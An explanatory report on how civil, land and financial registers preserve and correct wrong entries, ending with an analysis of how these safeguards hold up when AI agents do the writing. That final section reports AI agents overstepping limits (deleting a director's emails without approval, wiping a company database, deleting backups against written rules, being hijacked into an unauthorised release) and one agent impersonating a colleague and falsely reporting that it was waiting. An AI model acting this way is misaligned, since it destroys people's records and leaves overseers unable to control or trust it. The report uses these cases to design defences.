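Civil registers keep the wrong entry visible. Under section 29 of the Births and Deaths Registration Act 1953, which covers England and Wales, an officer corrects an error of fact in the margin "without any alteration of the original entry", the same words Parliament had used in 1874.

If a registrar recorded the wrong first name for a baby's father in 1960, the registrar who holds the book today can write the correct name in the margin but may not cross out the original. The parents must first produce a statutory declaration, a formal statement that it is a crime to falsify, setting out the error and the true facts. Two qualified informants, people the law recognises as able to report that birth, must make the declaration. If two are not available, two credible people who know the truth can make it instead. The Act now also has an alternative procedure for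 certain corrections.

Correcting a cause of death needs different evidence, because relatives are poorly placed to know the cause. If a medical examiner, a senior doctor who reviews deaths, certified the cause, that examiner must approve any correction. If a coroner discontinued an investigation because the cause became clear, the senior coroner must approve it.

The rule is less strict for clerical errors. Anyone the Registrar General authorises can correct one, and the Act leaves the method to regulations, so it matters what counts as clerical. A misspelt street name is an easy case, but a wrong digit in a date of birth might be a slip of the pen and could still change when someone can draw a pension.

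India's *Registration of Births and Deaths Act, 1969* applies the marginal rule more widely, to errors of form as well as substance and to entries made fraudulently or improperly. The registrar can cancel a whole entry, but only by writing a signed and dated note in the margin. Anyone reading a cancelled entry can still see its original content, who cancelled it and when. The Act has no direct equivalent of the two-informant requirement, because it leaves the registrar and each state's rules to determine what evidence is enough.

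A marginal note corrects an entry but leaves the original in place, so a wrong correction is as easy to undo as a wrong entry. The note does not change copies issued before the correction.

### Electronic registers and the missing margin

Paper registration also created a second record. The Births and Deaths Registration Act 1953 provides for local registrars to send quarterly returns to superintendent registrars, who in turn send returns to the Registrar General. If someone tampered with a local book, it would no longer match the central copy. The United Nations also includes durability in its definition of civil registration, which its *Principles and Recommendations for a Vital Statistics System* describes as continuous, permanent, compulsory and universal.

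The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 will move births and deaths in England and Wales to an electronic register. According to the government's *Impact assessment*, registrars will not need to keep a paper duplicate. The change has not happened yet. The government's implementation plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*, leaves electronic registration to the last of four stages because the technology must be in place first. A February 2026 update did not list it among the parts that had started.

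The 2025 Act also amends section 29, and registrars will follow the revised wording once the amendment takes effect. Whoever builds the new register should check whether that wording still requires the original entry to survive a correction, and whether the software preserves it. Bound books helped enforce the old rule because ink is difficult to remove without leaving a mark, but a database doesn't protect the original entry unless it is designed to.

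Software can reproduce the marginal notes of a paper register if the digital register is append-only, meaning that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or removed. The father's wrong name would stay where it was, and the correction would be a new entry that refers to the old one and records the officer, the date and the declaration. Every screen and certificate would then have to show the two together, because a program that read only the original name field would still return the wrong name. A person reading a paper page would be unlikely to make that mistake, since the note is beside the entry.

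Replacing the paper duplicate is harder. A backup of the same database helps against deletion, but it also copies any false entries. Reconciliation, the comparison of two independently kept records of the same facts to find differences, requires a second record that changes to the first cannot affect. A registry that stops keeping paper has to create that independent record deliberately.

### Living people recorded as dead

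A false entry can do a lot of harm without deleting anything. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, records deaths in a master file called the Numident, and some of the people it records as dead are alive. The SSA shares these death records with other federal agencies and outside organisations, which use them to prevent fraud.

The Social Security Administration (SSA) added 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found that 12,504 of them were wrong (0.22%, or about 34 people a day), according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). In 2019 the Social Security Advisory Board put the figure at about 8,000 a year. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the agency has become less careful, because the 2025 total is nearly twice the 3 million reports a year that the SSA cited in ThinkAdvisor's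 *Wrongly Declared Dead* (2025). The agency was probably recording many older deaths as well.

Some errors begin inside the agency, when an employee types the wrong Social Security number from a genuine death report. Others begin with a false report from a relative, a bank or another government body. In either case the entry has the right format, and computers elsewhere act on it. Banks close the person's account, lenders refuse credit and tax refunds arrive late. The SSA can also take back benefits it has paid, and the person can lose Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

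To correct the entry, the person visits an office with identification such as a passport. Staff remove the death from the Numident and update the payment records. They also provide a letter for the person to show to banks and employers, because the correction doesn't reach everyone who received the error. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Social Security death errors below 1%* (2025) describes the agency as quick to correct its records, but the agency has acknowledged, in statements reported by CBS News, that getting benefits back can be long and difficult.

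Unlike a marginal note, the SSA's method takes the false death out of the file. Staff are supposed to record separately why the death was there and why they removed it. The inspectors checked a random sample of 175 of the 24,219 beneficiaries who had at least one false death entry between 2020 and 2024. Staff had followed the rules for 95 of them. For 78, or 45%, they had not properly recorded the reason, and 61 of those cases had no form for it at all. In the other two cases, they had failed to update the payment records needed to reinstate any benefits.

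If the sample is representative, about 10,800 of the 24,219 people had a false death removed without a proper explanation. As a result, staff cannot tell whether a new death report for the same person repeats an old mistake, and the agency cannot work out which sources produce the most errors. The inspectors traced part of the problem to two sets of instructions, only one of which told staff to record the reason. Under the Indian rule, the correction itself would be a signed and dated note, so every correction would leave some record.

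### Delay, and false entries in the correct form

Corrections compete with ordinary work for staff time. Today's Conveyancer's *‘Meaningful progress’ in outstanding applications, HMLR annual report reveals* reports 433,000 outstanding applications at HM Land Registry, down 8% in a year. For each main type, 95% of outstanding applications are now less than nine months old, compared with nearly 20 months at the worst point. This is progress, but nine months is a long time for a wrong entry to stand, and a disputed rectification may still have to go through negotiation and a tribunal. In the United States, an advocate told ThinkAdvisor in March 2025 that mass layoffs at the SSA were making corrections slower than usual.

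Checks on individual applications can also miss a fraud that is visible only across several of them. HM Land Registry uncovered one such scheme after someone outside the registry called its fraud line to report suspicious activity at several addresses. The investigation linked a group of people and companies, some using aliases, to 29 applications on properties across London and the South East. The registry cancelled the fraudulent applications, and the main offender received a ten-year prison sentence in April 2025.

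Formal checks offer even less protection when the false entry comes from people with authority to make it. City Desk's *When government thinks you're dead, it upends lives* (2025) reports that in 2025 the US government deliberately added living immigrants to the deaths database, at the Department of Homeland Security's request, to pressure them to leave the country. No validation rule would have caught these entries, which cut people off from their livelihoods. Staff reinstated the numbers of dozens of people, but only after they went to local Social Security offices with identification.

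## How financial ledgers prevent deletion and reverse errors

Bookkeepers correct a ledger much as registrars correct a paper birth register, by adding a correction and leaving the wrong entry in place. But because ledger entries are amounts, a bookkeeper can cancel a wrong one exactly by posting its opposite, and anyone can check the result by adding up the entries.

### Cancelling an entry without deleting it

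In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into the ledger twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. In a bank's ledger, a debit lowers a customer's balance and a credit raises it.

Suppose Ms Ahmed asks her bank to pay £500 to Mr Browne, and a clerk credits Mr Brown by mistake. The clerk posts a compensating entry, a new entry that cancels the effect of an earlier one and leaves it visible. The clerk then posts the payment to Mr Browne.

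| Line | Debit | Credit | Ahmed's balance | Brown's balance | Browne's balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balances | | | £2,000 | £300 | £100 | £2,400 |
| 1. Wrong posting | Ahmed £500 | Brown £500 | £1,500 | £800 | £100 | £2,400 |
| 2. Compensating entry for line 1 | Brown £500 | Ahmed £500 | £2,000 | £300 | £100 | £2,400 |
| 3. Correct posting | Ahmed £500 | Browne £500 | £1,500 | £300 | £600 | £2,400 |

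The final balances are the same as if the clerk had paid the right man at the start. All three lines remain, so an auditor can see that Brown's account held £500 of someone else's money, and for how long. If the clerk had deleted line 1 and typed in line 3, the balances would also be right, but the ledger would contain no record of the mistake.

In double entry, the totals reveal changes that leave the two halves of a line unequal. If a fault erased only the credit half of line 3, Browne's balance would drop back to £100 and the total to £1,900, and the bank would know at once that something was missing. But this check misses the wrong posting in line 1, because its two halves are equal, and it would also miss the deletion of a whole line.

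Compensating entries can go wrong too. If a program posts line 2, receives no reply and posts it again, Ahmed ends up with £500 too much and Brown with £500 too little, and the total is still £2,400. Ledger software can prevent this by requiring every compensating entry to identify the line it cancels and rejecting a second one for the same line.

### Two ways of keeping a broker's records

Someone with enough access can ignore the convention and delete line 1. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a rule against this for broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities, such as shares and bonds, for customers or for themselves.

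Under SEC Rule 17a-4, a broker-dealer that kept its required records electronically had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC had optical disks such as CD-ROMs in mind when it adopted the requirement in 1997. It later accepted systems in which software alone blocks any change until the record's retention period ends.

The SEC added an alternative in 2022. A firm may now keep records in a system that allows changes, provided that the system also keeps an audit trail from which the firm can recreate an altered or erased original. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) sets out what this trail must contain:

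- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- "if applicable", the identity of the individual who took the action
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original

The change came about because hardly anyone used the write-once copies. Brokers' data changes constantly, so they kept one set of records for daily business and a second only for the regulator, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Even SEC staff usually asked for the working records unless they suspected that someone had altered them, which is the situation write-once copies are meant for.

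Trade associations had asked for a looser, general duty to have appropriate systems and controls. The SEC refused because it wanted "a specific and testable outcome". This seems right, and a registry can use the same test by having staff delete a record in a trial and check whether they can recover the original.

The phrase "if applicable" matters for AI agents because it means the trail must identify an individual only where there is one to name. The SEC had first proposed that the trail always identify an individual, but one commenter pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. The final rule requires the trail to record the time of an automated action, but a firm could dispute whether the last item on the list requires it to record what took the action. A registry that writes its own rule should avoid this dispute by requiring the trail to identify the program and the person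 responsible for it.

The rule also applies only to final records, not drafts. A broker-dealer must keep a daily list of its purchases and sales, for instance, but doesn't need an audit trail for every version of the list as it grows during the day. That is reasonable for a list that becomes official in the evening. But in a land register, a buyer's solicitor may rely on an entry minutes after someone makes it, so the audit trail would have to start with the entry itself.

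### Backups under the rule

The broker-dealer must also have either a backup system or another form of redundancy. A backup system must meet the same requirements as the main one and be able to replace it if it becomes temporarily or permanently inaccessible. Other forms of redundancy must ensure at least as much access to the records as a backup system would. The SEC mentions disk arrays, which store data across several disks, as one possibility.

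Copying every record to two disks protects against a broken disk, but a command to delete a record deletes it from both. In such a system, protection against a wrong deletion has to come from the write-once storage or the audit trail. The SEC let firms decide how far apart to keep their main and backup systems, noting only that they may need to be in different places.

The two permitted methods protect against somewhat different things.

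| What goes wrong | Write-once storage | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| A user tries to delete or overwrite a stored record | The storage blocks the command | The command may succeed, but the firm can recreate the original |
| A user saves a false record in the correct format | The false record stays | The false record stays, with the time of its creation |
| A user changes the working data before the firm makes its write-once copy | The copy contains the changed data | The trail shows the change if the record was already final |
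| An intruder obtains an administrator's credential | The records survive if the administrator cannot lift the block | The records survive if the administrator cannot alter the trail |
| The firm has to resume work after a loss | Staff work from a static copy that is hard to search | Staff restore records in the system they already use |

Write-once storage protects better against deletion than an audit trail does, because it leaves nothing to repair afterwards. An audit trail suits records that change every day. Firms may use both methods for different records, and a registry could combine them by allowing changes to the live register while keeping the audit trail in write-once storage.

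Both methods protect a record only for its retention period, which for most broker-dealer records is three or six years. Under those periods, protection for the record of a house bought in 1998 would have expired long ago. A land registry that buys a system designed for brokers should therefore check what happens to records when the period ends.

### Dual control

Rule 17a-4 requires records to be kept, but a false record can satisfy it. To stop false entries before they take effect, banks use dual control, in which one person (often called the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) releases it. The software has to enforce this separation by refusing a release from the login that made the entry.

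Dual control is good at catching typing errors. If a maker types £500,000 for a £50,000 invoice, a checker who looks at the invoice will probably notice. Dual control also means a dishonest employee needs an accomplice.

Additional checkers catch more errors when they examine the transaction independently. Suppose each person misses one error in 100. If three people work independently, all three will miss the same error only once in a million times (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100). But if the second and third people read only the first person's description of the transaction, they will tend to miss whatever the first person missed, and the combined miss rate could be close to one in 100.

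### Comparing independent books

Reconciliation can find errors that the people involved did not notice. Each day, bank staff compare the payments they expected to make and receive with the money that actually moved, and they investigate every difference, known as a break.

Securities depositories, which hold securities centrally as electronic entries, also check their accounts against a total. EU law requires them to verify at least once a day that the number of securities in an issue equals the sum of the holdings on their accounts. If a company has issued 1,000,000 shares and the accounts add up to 1,000,500, the accounts include 500 shares that the company never issued. The law also forbids overdrafts in securities, so a depository cannot hide an excess in one account with a negative balance in another.

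In the United States, firms called transfer agents keep what the SEC describes as the official record of who owns an issuer's securities. SEC Rule 17Ad-10 requires them to work on inaccuracies in their records until they resolve them, and to disclose them to the issuer and the regulator. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), they must also "buy-in" certain errors that put too many physical securities in circulation. For example, an agent responsible for 500 surplus shares priced at $40 each would spend $20,000 buying 500 shares in the market to remove the excess.

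The buy-in works because shares are interchangeable. Since each house is unique, a land registry that has promised the same house to two people can only choose between them and compensate the other.

Checking the total has the same weakness as double entry. If a clerk moves 500 shares to the wrong investor, the accounts still add up to 1,000,000. To find that error, the depository needs another record of who should hold what, such as the books of the investor's broker, and the broker must not have copied its figures from the depository. Land and civil registers can't use even the check on totals, because there is no fixed number of mortgages or deaths. Counting the entries therefore can't reveal that one is missing.

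### Why a correct ledger does not bring money back

In the £500 example, suppose Brown withdraws £700 while his balance is £800, leaving £100. When the clerk posts the compensating entry, his balance falls to minus £400. The ledger now correctly shows that Brown owes £400, but the bank has to persuade him to pay it.

Errors are harder to reverse in transfers between banks because of settlement finality, the principle that a payment or transfer of securities becomes irrevocable at a defined moment. The sender may be able to cancel before then, but afterwards the system will not undo the transfer, even if the sender goes bankrupt the same day. EU law protects finality in designated payment and securities systems, and many countries outside the EU have similar protections.

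A bank that receives £10 million in the morning may have paid it on to others by noon. If the first payment could still fail, every later payment that depended on it would also be in doubt, and banks would have to wait before using money they received.

Once a payment is final, the sender cannot pull the money back through the payment system, but the recipient may still have to return it. In New York, a person who receives money by mistake generally has to give it back, so the sender can ask for a new payment back and sue if the recipient refuses.

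New York law makes an exception for some mistaken payments to creditors. In *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica International* (1991), a company told its bank to repay a loan of nearly $2 million and then changed its mind, but the bank paid anyway. The state's highest court let the lender keep the money, reasoning that a creditor who receives what it is owed, without knowing of any mistake, should be able to treat the payment as "final and complete".

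### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

That exception nearly cost Citibank half a billion dollars. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan that a group of lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon in 2016, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest.

The payment was part of a larger transaction in which a few of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share of another. In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, the easiest way to record this was to enter the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it. Staff would then direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. The judgment by Furman (2021), in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, sets out what happened next:

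1. The maker entered the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default. To stop the principal from leaving, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, called FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, but filled in only PRINCIPAL.
2. The checker reviewed the entry, concluded that the principal would stay inside the bank, and asked a senior manager for final approval.
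3. The manager, who believed the same thing, replied: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."
4. As the checker released the payment, a warning appeared that funds would leave the bank. It gave no amount. The checker expected the interest to leave, so clicked "YES".
5. Shortly after 6 p.m., the checker confirmed to the team that the principal had gone to the wash account. In fact, it had gone to the lenders, and it was Citibank's own money.

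Citibank's procedure required three people to approve the payment, and all three did. The bank's manual named the three fields, but all three approvers misunderstood how the software worked in the same way. Adding a fourth person from the same team might well have made no difference.

Citibank's staff needed to see how much money was about to leave the bank. It was about $902 million, some 115 times what they intended to send. Citibank could have noticed the error, because at about 5:30 p.m. it had sent each lender a statement of the interest to expect. One investment fund's statement gave $29,544.59, and the fund then received $3,411,436.99. A program that compared the statements with the payments before releasing them could have stopped the whole transaction, even with no information about wash accounts.

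The checker began the routine reconciliation of discrepancies at about 9 a.m. the next day and had reported the missing principal by 9:37. Staff first blamed the software, and the manager sent the team a warning with the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work". During the day, they traced the error to the two empty fields. They sent the first requests to return the money at about 2:25 p.m., some 20 hours after the payment.

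### Two years in court

Many lenders returned the money, about $385 million, but the managers of 126 others kept roughly $500 million. Staff at some of these firms had been ready to return it. One analyst told colleagues that the money would go back "first thing tomorrow", but a managing director overruled the analyst. Another firm had already returned one client's share when it cancelled the transfers for two more.

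The lenders had a strong motive to keep the money. Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, but Citibank had mistakenly paid the lenders in full, to the cent.

In February 2021, Judge Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money. He accepted their evidence that they had taken the payment for a deliberate early repayment, since a bank error on this scale was almost unheard of. The lenders were owed the money, had not deceived anyone to get it, and, in his view, had no notice of the mistake when the payment arrived. He therefore found that they met the conditions of the 1991 exception.

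In September 2022, the appeal court cancelled the earlier judgment and sent the case back. The Second Circuit's *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022) gives two reasons. The lenders had notice of the mistake, and they were not yet entitled to repayment because the loan was not due for another three years. The law firm Vinson & Elkins' *Second Circuit Determines Agent's Mistaken Payment of Principal to Lenders* explains that the notice was inquiry notice, meaning that the circumstances should have led the lenders to ask about the payment. None of the firms that kept the money had contacted Citibank or Revlon to ask.

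Citibank won its appeal partly through luck. If the loan had been due that day and Revlon had been healthy, the dispute would have looked much more like the 1991 case, and the bank might have lost. The bank had also persuaded the trial court, within days of suing, to forbid the firms from moving the money, which kept legal reversal possible. In the invented case of the mistaken mortgage discharge, nobody froze the £300,000 that the seller received.

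After the 2021 ruling, and before the appeal was decided, standard loan agreements began to include "erroneous payment" clauses, according to Vinson & Elkins. In these clauses, also known as Revlon blockers, lenders agree in advance how to handle mistaken payments. This works for lenders because they all sign the same document. A land registry has no contract with the next buyer of a house, so only legislation could set such rules for a register.

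### Whether a blockchain solves the problem

A blockchain is a ledger with copies on many computers. New entries are added in blocks, and each block contains a short code calculated from the previous block. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, and the altered copy differs from the others. Deleting history would require control over most of the network, which is an advantage over a database that a single owner can erase. A blockchain with many independent operators would probably have survived the command that deleted PocketOS's database.

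But the codes show only that nobody has changed an entry since it joined the chain. If an agent with a valid credential records the discharge of a mortgage that the borrower is still repaying, every computer on the network stores the false discharge. On many blockchains, a token (a digital unit that can represent a share or other asset) moves only with its holder's private key, a secret code that works as a credential, so the victim of a wrong transfer needs the recipient's cooperation to get the token back.

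The Depository Trust Company (DTC), the main US securities depository, is running a pilot that lets its participants hold their rights to securities as tokens on a blockchain. Under the terms in a letter published by the SEC (2025), DTC may use only blockchains that let it deal with "erroneous entries, lost tokens, or malfeasance". The law firm Dechert (2025) adds that DTC can do this without the holders' private keys.

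DTC can create tokens, destroy them or transfer them by force in limited circumstances, according to Morgan Lewis' *New SEC Guidance Provides Regulatory Pathway for DTC Securities Tokenization Services* (2026). Its official record is its own system, LedgerScan, rather than the blockchain, though LedgerScan takes account of what happens on the chain. When DTC reverses a transfer, the wrong transfer stays in the chain's history and a new one cancels it. This is another compensating entry, which a bank could also make in a paper ledger.

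On 1 September 2026, the SEC proposed letting a transfer agent use a blockchain as the official record of ownership. Jones Day's *Recordkeeping in the Blockchain Era* (2026) lists the conditions. The agent would have to keep exclusive control of the record, protect it against unauthorised change or destruction, and maintain an audit trail showing what each user did. It would also have to keep the details of deleted holdings for six years.

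These conditions would remove some of a blockchain's advantages. Jones Day thinks it unlikely that an agent could keep the entire record on a network it does not operate. If the agent operates the whole network, it could in principle rewrite every copy, and the protection would again depend on who holds the agent's credentials. The SEC has asked for comments on records that exist only on a blockchain outside the agent's exclusive control, so the final rule may be more flexible.

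Privacy creates another weak point. The record must include each owner's full name and postal address, which few people would want on a public network, so an agent would probably keep them in an ordinary private database. If someone deleted that database, the blockchain would still show that a particular digital wallet held 500 shares, but not who owned the wallet.

The SEC has asked whether transfer agents that keep their records only on an unalterable blockchain should be exempt from its rules on deletion and retention. Free Writings & Perspectives' *From Paper Ledgers to Blockchain* (2026) quotes the reasoning that such records "cannot be 'deleted' in the traditional sense". An exemption might make sense for the number of shares in each wallet, but it would be a mistake for names and addresses in a separate database, which anyone with the right credential can delete.

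A registry that adopted a blockchain would still have to decide who can correct it. False entries would keep their effect if nobody could correct them, but a credential that allowed corrections would be as dangerous as an administrator's password to an ordinary database. An AI agent that obtained this credential could transfer property without the owner's consent, and each wrong transfer would remain in effect until someone with the same power reversed it.

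## Which of these safeguards still work when an AI agent does the writing

Registries and banks designed their safeguards around people, and an AI agent differs from a human clerk on five points. A clerk works slowly, can lose a job or go to prison, makes different mistakes from other clerks, uses the screens the registry provides, and may stop when a result looks odd. People don't always behave this way, as Citibank's three approvers showed, but enough do to make the safeguards useful.

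| Result | Safeguard | What it assumes about the writer | What follows for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers unchanged | Append-only history | Nothing | Old entries survive a mistaken command |
| Transfers unchanged | Compensating entries | Nothing | A program can post thousands at once |
| Transfers unchanged | Write-once storage | Nothing | The storage blocks the agent's delete command like anyone else's |
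| Transfers unchanged | Reconciliation | It cannot change the second record | The comparison still works, but a daily one can let a whole day's errors through |
| Transfers after redesign | Dual control | Its errors differ from the checker's | The checker needs separate evidence |
| Transfers after redesign | Notices | It works slowly enough for someone to object first | The database has to hold the entry until the notice period ends |
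| Transfers after redesign | Signatures | It has read what it signs and fears punishment | A named person signs, for no more than they can check |
| Transfers after redesign | Audit trails | It is an identifiable person | The trail names the program, its version, its instructions and the person responsible |
| Loses most of its force | Personal liability | It fears punishment | Liability affects only the people around the agent |
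| Loses most of its force | Written instructions | It remembers rules and obeys them | The database has to refuse forbidden changes |
| Loses most of its force | Spot checks sized for human output | It makes a few dozen entries a day | Samples have to grow with output |

Four of the safeguards work the same way when an AI agent does the writing, because they act on the data regardless of who wrote it. They still don't stop false entries from going in.

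### Speed and the number of wrong entries

A simple formula gives the exposure, meaning the number of wrong entries that build up before anyone notices:

wrong entries = entries per hour × share wrong × hours until detection

Suppose a rule in the written instructions is faulty, every entry made under it is wrong, and staff find out after eight hours. A clerk who makes five entries an hour would have made 40 wrong entries. The agent in the example register, which makes 1,200 an hour, would have made 9,600. It could only make that many if there were a backlog, because 9,600 entries is more than two days' normal intake.

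At the agent's rate of 1,200 entries an hour, staff would have to detect the fault within two minutes to hold it to 40 wrong entries. If detection still took eight hours, the agent could make only five entries an hour, which is no faster than the clerk. If staff detected the fault within an hour, the agent could make 40 entries an hour. At that rate it could process the day's 190 transfers and 10 title closures in five hours, but the 800 mortgage discharges would take another 20.

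A registry would need 240 clerks to match the agent's output, so comparing it with one clerk is a little unfair. If all 240 followed the faulty rule, they would also make 9,600 wrong entries. But any of them might question the rule, and a clerk who misread a correct rule would spoil only their own 40 entries, while an agent would be likely to repeat the mistake in every similar case.

Faults that affect only some entries are harder to find. Suppose the agent makes 9,600 entries in eight hours, 96 of them (1%) are wrong, and a supervisor checks 20 entries a day. That is half of a clerk's daily output but only one in 480 of the agent's entries. Each day's sample has about an 18% chance of including a wrong entry. On average, the supervisor would take five or six working days to find the first one, and by then the register would contain more than 500 wrong entries.

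Speed also weakens notices, because an agent can warn an owner and complete the entry within the same minute. The warning protects the owner only if the database delays the entry.

### Liability and signatures

Punishment still deters the people who supply the information. A relative who knowingly reports a death that did not happen commits the same offence whether a clerk or an agent makes the entry. But an agent has no money, career or liberty to lose, so replacing the clerk with one removes the clerk's personal reason to be careful. The law can hold the registry or its supplier liable instead, which gives them a reason to test the agent well, but liability can influence the agent only through people's decisions about how to build and run it.

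*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes tying insurance to specific promises that an insurer can check against records, such as never running a destructive tool without approval. In one incident it reviews, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She believed the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. If the software had recorded her consent separately, and the deletions had gone through a structured tool, an insurer could have used the records to identify each unapproved deletion. The promise works less well for shell commands, because a person can approve a command without knowing which files it will delete.

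A signature identifies who made a statement and exposes that person to blame if it is false. An agent's credential can identify the agent, but only a person can take the blame, and a person signing for 9,600 entries in eight hours would have three seconds to check each one. A registry could ask for individual signatures only on the 200 transfers and closures a day, which would leave almost two and a half minutes for each. For the other entries, a named person could sign for the rule the agent follows and its test results.

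### Written rules and official routes

Agents sometimes break explicit prohibitions. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether agents still acted on withdrawn instructions that remained in their memory. Even when a current rule prohibited the unsafe action, agents chose it in 12.9% of trials.

Most of these violations came from the scenario about deleting backups, where the rate was 46.1%, compared with 4.6% across the other four. The backup rule was the only one with an exception, which land registration rules often have. It allowed deletion if a security officer approved it in writing. This scenario was also the only one in which the withdrawn text claimed priority, so it is unclear whether the exception or the claim of priority confused the agents.

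The agents never deleted logs, which the study attributes to their training rather than to the rule. Such training is unlikely to protect a registry, because removing a mortgage from the register is a routine task that a model has not been trained to refuse.

Pressure to finish a task may make AI agents break rules more often. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents work without a user on tasks that conflict with a written rule, such as a ban on deleting mailboxes needed for a lawsuit. Whenever an agent stops, the surrounding program prompts it to continue. *Unfinished-Bench* warns that tests without this pressure may understate violations. A registry's agent would face similar pressure if a program kept giving it the next application.

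Caseworkers mostly use the screens they are given, so a registry can build many of its checks into those screens. An agent may bypass them, as PocketOS's did. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) distinguishes the work an agent is responsible for from the actions the system allows, and points out that access controls enforce only the second. It cites the Cline software project, where an agent that sorted problem reports shared broad credentials with the system that published new releases. An attacker took control of the agent, which led to an unauthorised release affecting a tool with millions of users.

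A registry has to put its checks in the database, where they apply to every change, however it is made. For example, a restriction on a title protects the owner from an agent if the database rejects entries that breach it, but not if it only triggers a warning on a caseworker's screen.

### Odd results

A clerk who has removed the same lender's mortgage from 40 houses in one morning might ring the lender to check, but agents often carry on despite signs of a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence of the mistake had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

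In one example, an agent needed information from a colleague, Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The percentages should be read with some caution, because a language model labelled the runs and the sample leaves out any run in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the case of the faulty rule by giving ten models tasks in which some of the information was missing, irrelevant or wrong. Average success fell by 22% on professional work such as corporate law and by 26% on tasks using ordinary software. On the professional tasks, incorrect procedures did slightly more damage than any other alteration. In 30 failed runs that the researchers read, all by one model, the model rarely questioned the altered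 material. Success fell less than half as much on average for the three most capable models as for the others, so newer agents may cope better.

Agents can also fail to use unexpected information that would help them. For *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted solutions in test environments. In one environment, agents saw documentation in over 90% of attempts for a command that returned the complete answer, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of curiosity, though some agents may have avoided the command because it looked like cheating.

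A registry shouldn't rely on the agent to stop when something looks wrong. A separate program can count discharges per lender and halt the agent when the number is unusual.

### Whether a second AI makes an independent checker

Dual control works best when the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the maker's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

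both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero when the errors are unrelated.

Suppose the example register receives 1,000 false discharge applications. One model would accept 10% of them and the other 5%.

| Relation between the two models' errors | False applications that both accept |
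|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 5 |
| Average for models from different families (ρ = 0.26) | 22 |
| Average for models from the same family (ρ = 0.36) | 29 |
| The second model's errors are all shared | 50 |

The researchers took the two averages from 15 models that anyone can download, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, not their written answers. In this example, a checker from another family prevents seven more errors than one from the same family. Halving both models' error rates would prevent more, cutting the same-family figure from 29 to about 14. In the study itself, mixing families made little difference. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

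Better models don't necessarily solve this, because they tend to make more similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more closely matching errors, even when they came from different companies.

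Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one was right.

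Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to, because checkers tend to share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation). With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they still differed from the majority of 100 people 9.1% of the time. By a similar estimate, panels of people had between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people share errors too, but less than the models do.

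Even these correlations can understate the risk that every checker fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

One cause is that models misread the same instructions in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote 48 programs from one specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected by chance. Many programs calculated the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by humans had failed together in a similar way in a 1986 experiment with the same specification. If two models receive the same faulty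 registry rule, choosing them from different companies gives little protection.

A second model can still help. In the same experiment, letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have given, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that adding a different model caught more planted errors than repeating the review with the same one, but a weak reviewer offered no advantage.

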